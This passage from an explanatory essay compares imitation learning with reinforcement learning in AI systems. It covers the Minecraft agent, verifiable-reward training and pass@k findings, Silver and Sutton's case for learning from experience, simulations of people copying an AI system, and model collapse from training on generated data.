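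The team then gave a model rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player over 20 minutes. The model played about 1.3 million ten-minute games, or more than 20 years of continuous play. The version that had learned from all the videos and then from the early-game ones did best:

| Item obtained within a game | Human players | After imitation and reward |
|---|---|---|
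| Iron pickaxe | 57% | Over 80% |
| Diamonds | 15% | Almost 20% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 12% | 2.5% |

The model passed people on the first two items but remained well below them on the third. A model that received the same rewards without imitation made almost no progress. Collecting a log takes 60 consecutive attack actions. An agent that attacked at random half the time would manage this about once in a billion billion tries, so it would almost never get a reward to learn from.

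During the second stage, the model also had to keep the skills it had copied, so Baker and colleagues penalised it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, it stopped progressing after the crafting table, probably because it lost skills such as making a pickaxe before it got far enough to be rewarded for them.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Language models now commonly go through a similar second stage of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It suits mathematics and programming because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a program can often check the outcome. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining.

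The model receives a question $x$ and writes a response $y$, which usually includes its reasoning. A checker gives a reward $r(x,y)$ of 1 if the final answer is right, or if the program the model wrote passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the expected reward, as in any reinforcement learning.

In a common method, the model answers the same question several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right, so the average is 0.25. Training makes the right attempts more probable because they are 0.75 above average, and the wrong ones less probable because they are 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the question. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that rewards are especially rare when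 a model hasn't encountered a subject or style of reasoning before. They were similarly rare for the Minecraft model that hadn't watched anyone play.

Feedback from a checker can correct mistakes that most people share, because the checker rewards the right answer however unpopular it is. Lowering the temperature acts like a vote, so it repeats those mistakes. The checker's reward also comes from the outcome itself, unlike the inferred rewards discussed earlier.

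### Solving a problem once in many tries

It is less clear whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using the ones it has. Researchers study this with a measure called pass@k, in which a problem counts as solved if at least one of the model's $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is $1-(1-p)^k$.

For example, a pretrained model might solve one problem on 10 percent of attempts and a harder one on 2 percent. After reinforcement learning, it might solve the first on 90 percent of attempts but never solve the second.

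| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6% | 42% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning does far better than the original when each gets one attempt, but with 128 attempts the original nearly always solves both problems. Reinforcement learning made one solution easy to get, but the model lost the other. In this case, the original had already learned both solutions through imitation, but not how to tell them from its wrong attempts.

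Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models when they compared several model families before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but their starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the starting version of a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts kept falling.

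More attempts also allow more lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. The starting model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 very hard questions from a school mathematics test, and to five of the six problems the researchers could judge from a more advanced competition. Results were similar in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

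Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained model's solutions were new. On one competition, the starting model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model solved. For two of these problems, the starting model gave the trained model's solutions high probabilities, similar to those of its own more typical answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied made models more efficient without giving them new ways to reason, and that it often narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. Similarly, AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning network was stronger on its own but supplied the search with less variety.

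There is a mathematical reason to expect something like this. Suppose training penalises a model for moving away from its starting distribution $\pi_0$, as the Minecraft team did. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy for a single question is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is 1,000, the total probability of right answers rises from 2 percent to about 95 percent, but an answer with zero probability stays at zero. Many developers leave out the penalty, but they can still reward only the answers that the model produces.

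The formula treats each question separately, but training a neural network on one question changes how it answers others, so real gains are possible. Suppose a hard problem requires two techniques, and the starting model applies each correctly on 1 percent of attempts. It would solve the problem once in 10,000 tries and have only a 2.5 percent chance of solving it in 256 tries. If training on easier problems raises its success with each technique to 90 percent, it would solve the hard problem 81 percent of the time, even if training never rewarded a solution to it.

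This is the idea behind a curriculum, which moves from easier problems to harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond what it could do before. It cites earlier work with related aims, including *Rewarding the Unlikely*, which aims to make reinforcement learning do more than sharpen the model's original distribution. An obvious way is to give more weight to correct solutions that the model rarely produces, so that training doesn't discard them in favour of common ones.

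The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues tested particular models and methods, and they left open whether much longer training would change the result. When they let the model make 32 attempts per question in training instead of 8, it did slightly better when tested with many attempts, but still worse than the starting model. A curriculum could succeed where these methods failed without contradicting their findings. Whether a model has gone "beyond the base model" also depends on the number of attempts allowed, because even a program that picked tokens at random would find every solution with an astronomically large number of attempts.

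Researchers also disagree about where models get the habit of checking and revising their work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reasoning behaviours as arising spontaneously from reinforcement learning. Yet Yue and colleagues cite several studies that trace this habit to the model before reinforcement learning, and they found examples of it in their own starting models. Both accounts can be partly right, since a behaviour may be rare until reward makes it common.

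Copying a stronger model did expand what a weaker one could solve. Yue and colleagues tested a small model trained on long written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The small model solved more problems than its starting version, no matter how many attempts both were given. In this comparison, imitation, unlike reinforcement learning, added new ways of reasoning, although the teacher's solutions came partly from reinforcement learning.

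Feedback can make a useless model useful even if it only raises the odds of solutions the model could already produce. Someone who needs an answer can't use a model that is right once in 128 attempts unless they can check all 128. But people already knew the answers to most of these test problems. The dispute is about whether a model can exceed its own earlier version, and resolving it wouldn't settle whether a model can exceed the people it learned from.

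### Does human data set a limit?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that copying people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. Their reason is that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs aren't in the existing data. They also think developers will soon have used most of the human data that could still improve a strong system.

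They illustrate this with science. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved past these ideas by making predictions, running experiments and changing their minds. Without testing ideas against the world in this way, they argue, a system becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

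Silver and Sutton think human approval doesn't solve this. A system can learn that an odd-looking cake recipe tastes good if people bake the cake and report how it tasted, but not if an expert judges the recipe only by reading it. They therefore want systems to learn from the consequences of their actions, such as exam results, heart rates or the measured strength of a new material.

One objection is that human data contains observations as well as beliefs, and those observations can support better predictions than the writers could make, as in the earlier examples of Venus and the neuroscience abstracts. But this objection holds only if the records contain enough evidence. Ancient texts, for example, did not contain enough to work out the structure of the atom.

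Another objection is that learning from experience has often depended on imitation to get started. The Minecraft model learned almost nothing from reward until it had copied people. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it had the complete rules, could simulate millions of games and always received the result. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind didn't move from simulations to open-ended problems, and that human data gave later systems their breadth. They propose combining that breadth with the ability to discover things.

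Feedback from the real world can also be slow or misleading. A game of Go may produce a result within minutes, while it might take years to see whether a medical system's advice prevented a disease. A system rewarded for a lower heart rate could recommend too much rest. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users adjust the reward as they see the results, which could correct obvious mistakes. But this brings back some dependence on human judgement, and users may not notice a mistake that takes years to do harm.

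The evidence from Go supports the view that feedback can give a system abilities that imitation didn't. The evidence from language models is less favourable, at least for the methods Yue and colleagues tested, though they recommend longer interaction with an environment as a way forward.

### Dividing the credit in current systems

As of 2026, the leading language models combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, and they can also use tools and compute for a long time before answering. If one of them proves a theorem that mathematicians couldn't, the whole system has outperformed them on that problem. But we can't tell from the proof whether imitation alone could have produced it, because the reinforcement learning, the tools or the extra computation may have been essential.

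It is also hard to tell how much feedback added in AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system for formal mathematics that worked on competition problems instead of research. According to Silver and Sutton, writing in April 2025, it first learned from around 100,000 human proofs, then generated another hundred million by interacting with a program that checks formal proofs. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Machine-made proofs outnumbered human ones by a thousand to one, but we can't infer from that how much each contributed. The human proofs may have been as necessary as the videos were in Minecraft, or the system might have managed without them, as AlphaGo Zero did without human games.

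Removing one part of a system at a time would help separate the parts' contributions, as the AlphaGo team did when it tested its networks with and without search. For a new theorem, researchers could generate many attempted proofs with the pretrained model and use a checker to find any that work. If one worked, the proof came from imitation and the checker only selected it. If none of a million attempts worked, the later training or the tools probably mattered, although the pretrained model might still have been able to produce every step but very unlikely to put them together.

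## When imitators become the source for later imitators

In the cases so far, the demonstrators learned nothing from the imitator. But when people act on a model's answers or publish text it wrote, later models learn partly from the output of earlier ones. Some researchers have studied this loop by adding an AI system to Rogers' model and measuring how well the population does. Others train models repeatedly on generated data and measure what gets lost.

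### An AI system among Rogers' copiers

Collins and colleagues added an AI system to the simulation described earlier, in which 1,000 agents live in an environment that changes in 1 percent of time steps. Each time step works like this:

1. Every agent either learns individually, which succeeds 62.7 percent of the time once its cost is included, or copies another agent or the AI system for free.
2. Agents with the right behaviour survive with a probability of 0.93, and the others with a probability of 0.85.
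3. New agents replace the dead and usually inherit a survivor's way of learning.
4. The AI system updates to match the population. If 58 percent of agents behave appropriately, an agent that copies the AI system has a 58 percent chance of getting the right behaviour.

In the long run, about 58 percent of agents behaved appropriately, the same share as without the AI system. Making the AI system easier or more reliable to copy than another agent didn't raise that share. As in Rogers' original model, copying spreads until it is no better than individual learning.

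The fourth step makes the AI system an exact imitator, which is only as good as the average member. When 58 percent of 1,000 agents were right, a system that always gave the most common behaviour would nearly always be right. But when the environment changed, it would keep giving the old behaviour for as long as most agents were copying that behaviour. The simulations don't include such a system.

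Collins and colleagues did test several other changes:

| Change to the model | Effect on how often the population is right |
|---|---|
| The AI system is available only when it is expected to beat individual learning | None, although agents use it much less |
| Agents check what they copied and learn individually if it is wrong | A gain, which is smaller when the world changes quickly |
| The AI system updates less often | Little effect at first, then harm, especially in a fast-changing world |
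| The AI system can also learn from the environment | A large gain if this is cheap and usually works, but harm if it often fails and agents don't check |
| Each use of the AI system makes an agent worse at individual learning | Lower than when agents check and keep their skills |

The second change is critical social learning, which also solved the problem among Rogers' copiers. An agent that copies a system that is 58 percent accurate, then tries for itself if that fails, is right about 84 percent of the time. The system then copies these more accurate agents, so the information it passes on improves. Deciding in advance whether to use the system doesn't have this effect, because the agent still gets only one attempt.

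With the last change, each use of the AI system multiplies an agent's chance of learning successfully alone by 0.9, so seven uses cut that chance by more than half. When agents could also copy people, which carried a higher penalty but didn't make them worse at learning alone, they came to prefer this to using the AI system, and the population kept doing well.

Checking works so well in these simulations partly because agents can always tell whether a behaviour is right. But Collins and colleagues cite evidence that real users often accept wrong answers from a model. They also caution that their simulations are highly simplified. In them, one behaviour is right for everyone and the AI system learns equally from the whole population, whereas real training data represents some groups much better than others. They offer the results as an aid to intuition rather than a forecast.

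A follow-up, *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor et al., 2025), gave the agents three AI systems. One learned from the individual learners, one from the copiers and one from everyone. When agents picked a source at random, 57.8 percent of the population was right. When a coordinator told each agent how to learn and from whom, 92.6 percent was right. But the coordinator tracked how well each source performed, so this result too depended on information about outcomes.

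People may need help deciding whom to rely on. Bhatt and colleagues had 80 people answer mathematics questions. Participants who could hand questions to an AI system or another person got 58 percent right, slightly less than the 60 percent in an earlier group that worked alone. A third group received suggestions about whom to rely on and had to hand over the next question on a topic after getting one wrong. It scored 65 percent.

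### How repeated copying loses rare cases

The AI system in these simulations knows the population's average exactly, but a real model has to estimate it from a finite sample. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when estimation errors build up over generations, and called the result model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses information about rare cases (the tails of the distribution). In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

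Suppose a dialect word makes up one in every 1,000 words. A model learns the word frequencies in a sample of 1,000 words and generates another 1,000, and the next model learns only from those. The dialect word has a 37 percent chance of being missing from the first sample, and once it is missing from a sample, no later model can produce it. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84 percent. A word that makes up half the text is very unlikely to disappear for a long time. But if the process continues indefinitely, one word eventually makes up all the text, and each word's chance of being that word equals its original frequency. Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift.

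The same thing happens with continuous data. Suppose the original data follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$. Each generation draws $n$ samples, calculates their mean and variance, and generates the next data from a bell curve with those values. The estimated mean is slightly wrong each time, and the errors add up. After $t$ generations, the expected squared error of the mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_t-\mu_0)^2\big] = \frac{t\,\sigma^2}{n},$$

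which grows without limit. The variance behaves differently. Each generation multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, but such factors tend to shrink a quantity when they are applied repeatedly. For example, a 50 percent rise followed by a 50 percent fall leaves 75 percent. With 100 samples per generation, the variance typically falls to about 36 percent of its original value after 100 generations and to less than 1 percent after 500.

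Shumailov and colleagues prove both results, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the wandering mean, not the loss of variety, causes the growing error. In a typical run, the mean stops wandering, because samples with almost no variance can hardly move it. The expected error keeps growing because of a few rare runs in which the variance becomes very large. *Context Collapse* (2026), a paper on the same process, argues that what almost every run does is more informative than the average over runs.

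Finite samples are only one source of error. A network may also be unable to represent the true distribution, or training may fail to find the best fit. These errors can add to the loss of rare cases and can make a model produce things that were never in the original data.

### Experiments with language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model that Meta had already pretrained. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of the training passages, trained a new copy on those continuations, and repeated the process. Training on the real articles lowered the first model's average perplexity on Wikipedia text from 115 to 34, but perplexity was higher in later generations. Those generations wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have written. By the ninth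 generation, the continuation of a prompt about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

When each generation's training set included a random 10 percent of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Even without that data, the models didn't become completely useless. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the experiment, perplexity rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's.

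The models generated text with beam search, which probably made matters worse. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling from the learned distribution. *ForTIFAI* (2025) notes that such methods over-represent common patterns even if the model has learned the distribution perfectly. The experiment therefore combined copying errors with a form of sharpening, and it doesn't show how much damage each did.

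### Keeping the original data

Most early experiments replaced each generation's training data with the next generation's output. On the web, old text mostly stays where it is and new text is added to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases by pretraining sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. When generated stories replaced the previous data, the models became steadily worse at predicting held-out original stories. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, performance stayed the same or improved. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so "original" here doesn't mean human.)

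Adding data also gives later models more to learn from, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried replacing the old stories with an equally large set of generated ones. Performance still declined, though more slowly.

They also worked out the errors for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If the first model's expected error is 1, replacing the data each time gives an error of $n$ after $n$ generations. Keeping everything gives

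$$1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64.$$

The newest batch makes up only $1/n$ of the accumulated data, so its noise has $1/n$ of the effect on the model and $1/n^2$ of the effect on the squared error. Replacing the data with ever larger generated sets falls in between:

| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with a larger generated set | Keep everything |
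|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

By the hundredth generation, only 1 percent of the accumulated data is original, yet the error is still below the limit. A follow-up, *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse*, reports the same pattern in three more settings, including further training of language models.

A limit on the average error doesn't guarantee that rare cases survive, because losing them may hardly affect the average. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw signs of this in a model that generates faces. Its error rose slowly even when they kept all the data. Later faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details like glasses.

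### Where the debate stands

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

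Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the accumulation study, conclude that the popular prediction that future models will be useless is overstated, because developers don't throw away their old data. But they consider the loss of rare cases a real threat. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that languages with little available text may suffer from this loss earlier and more severely, since much of what they contribute is already rare in the data.

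Work from 2026 mostly examines when collapse happens. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. It finds that a model can train entirely on generated data without collapsing if that data comes from a stable source, such as a model that itself learns only from stable sources. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses generators of the kind used for images when they get some fresh real data in every round, and describes the distribution they eventually settle on. Fresh data, unlike a model's own output, can bring back rare cases that have disappeared. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to forecast how likely a model's coverage of rare cases is to fall below a given level within a limited number of rounds, allowing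 for recovery along the way.

### Sharpening more than once

Lowering the temperature can remove a crowd's scattered errors, but it also removes the disagreement that a later vote would need. If every generation learns perfectly from the previous one's output and answers at temperature $\tau$, then $k$ generations have the same effect as answering once at temperature $\tau^k$. Even a mild setting of 0.9 becomes about 0.35 after ten generations. At 0.5, the two questions used earlier to illustrate voting develop like this:

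| | Right on Nora and Felix's question | Right on the question with a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers | 55% | 30% |
| First model | 75% | 30% |
| Second model | 94% | 16% |
| Third model | Over 99% | 4% |

Most of the benefit on the left comes in the first two generations. On the right, the first model looks harmless, but the correct minority answer has almost disappeared by the third. If people later found a way to check the answers, they could select plenty of correct ones from the original data but very few from the third model's output.

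Generated text can also count as many votes when it should count as one. In the earlier example, a majority vote among 101 independent people, each right 60 percent of the time, was right about 98 percent of the time. If 60 of the 101 answers to each question instead came from one model that is right 60 percent of the time, and all 60 were identical, they would decide every vote, and accuracy would fall to 60 percent. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that variety among models offers some protection.

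The claim that sharpening one generation weakens voting in the next is an inference from this arithmetic. Gerstgrasser and colleagues came closest to testing it, in experiments with children's stories. When they replaced the old stories with generated ones, performance declined faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. It didn't decline at either temperature when they kept the old stories. But they measured how well the models predicted text, not whether a vote could still correct the models' answers, and they left a temperature of zero to future work.

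### Generated data that someone has checked

Repeated training on generated data can also make a system much better. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player by learning only from its own games, but its search and the result of each game gave every generation new information about what worked.

A language model can use generated data in a similar way if a program checks its answers. If the model solves a problem on 2 percent of its attempts, training on all of them keeps its success rate at 2 percent, but training only on the successful ones teaches it the solution. The checker supplies a reward, so the model is no longer copying uncritically. In the simulations with an AI system, agents that check what they copied play the same role as the checker.

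Checking alone doesn't protect variety. A checker can't restore a solution that the model no longer produces, and the reinforcement learning that Yue and colleagues studied often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. The effect of checking also depends on what the checker measures. People who post a chatbot's answers online usually choose which ones to post, which may remove obvious nonsense but keep persuasive mistakes. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the effect of this human filtering to future work.

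### How far the parallel with Rogers goes

In both Rogers' model and model collapse, learners copy other copiers, and fewer of them learn directly from the original source of information. But the information deteriorates for different reasons. In Rogers' model, it goes out of date because the environment changes, so the problem disappears if the environment stays constant. Shumailov and colleagues stress that model collapse happens even when the true distribution stays the same, because each finite sample loses some information about it. Rogers' formulas omit this kind of sampling error.

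In his model, the population also corrects itself, because individual learners multiply when copied information gets bad enough. Human data isn't added to a training set automatically in this way, so developers have to notice the problem and decide to act.

The two problems also need different remedies. An archive of human text from before chatbots became common can preserve rare words and unusual opinions, but it doesn't contain the name of a minister appointed last week. Keeping old data may even slow a model's response to such a change, since the outdated answers remain in the training set. New observations of the world can help with both problems, but only if people or machines keep making them.
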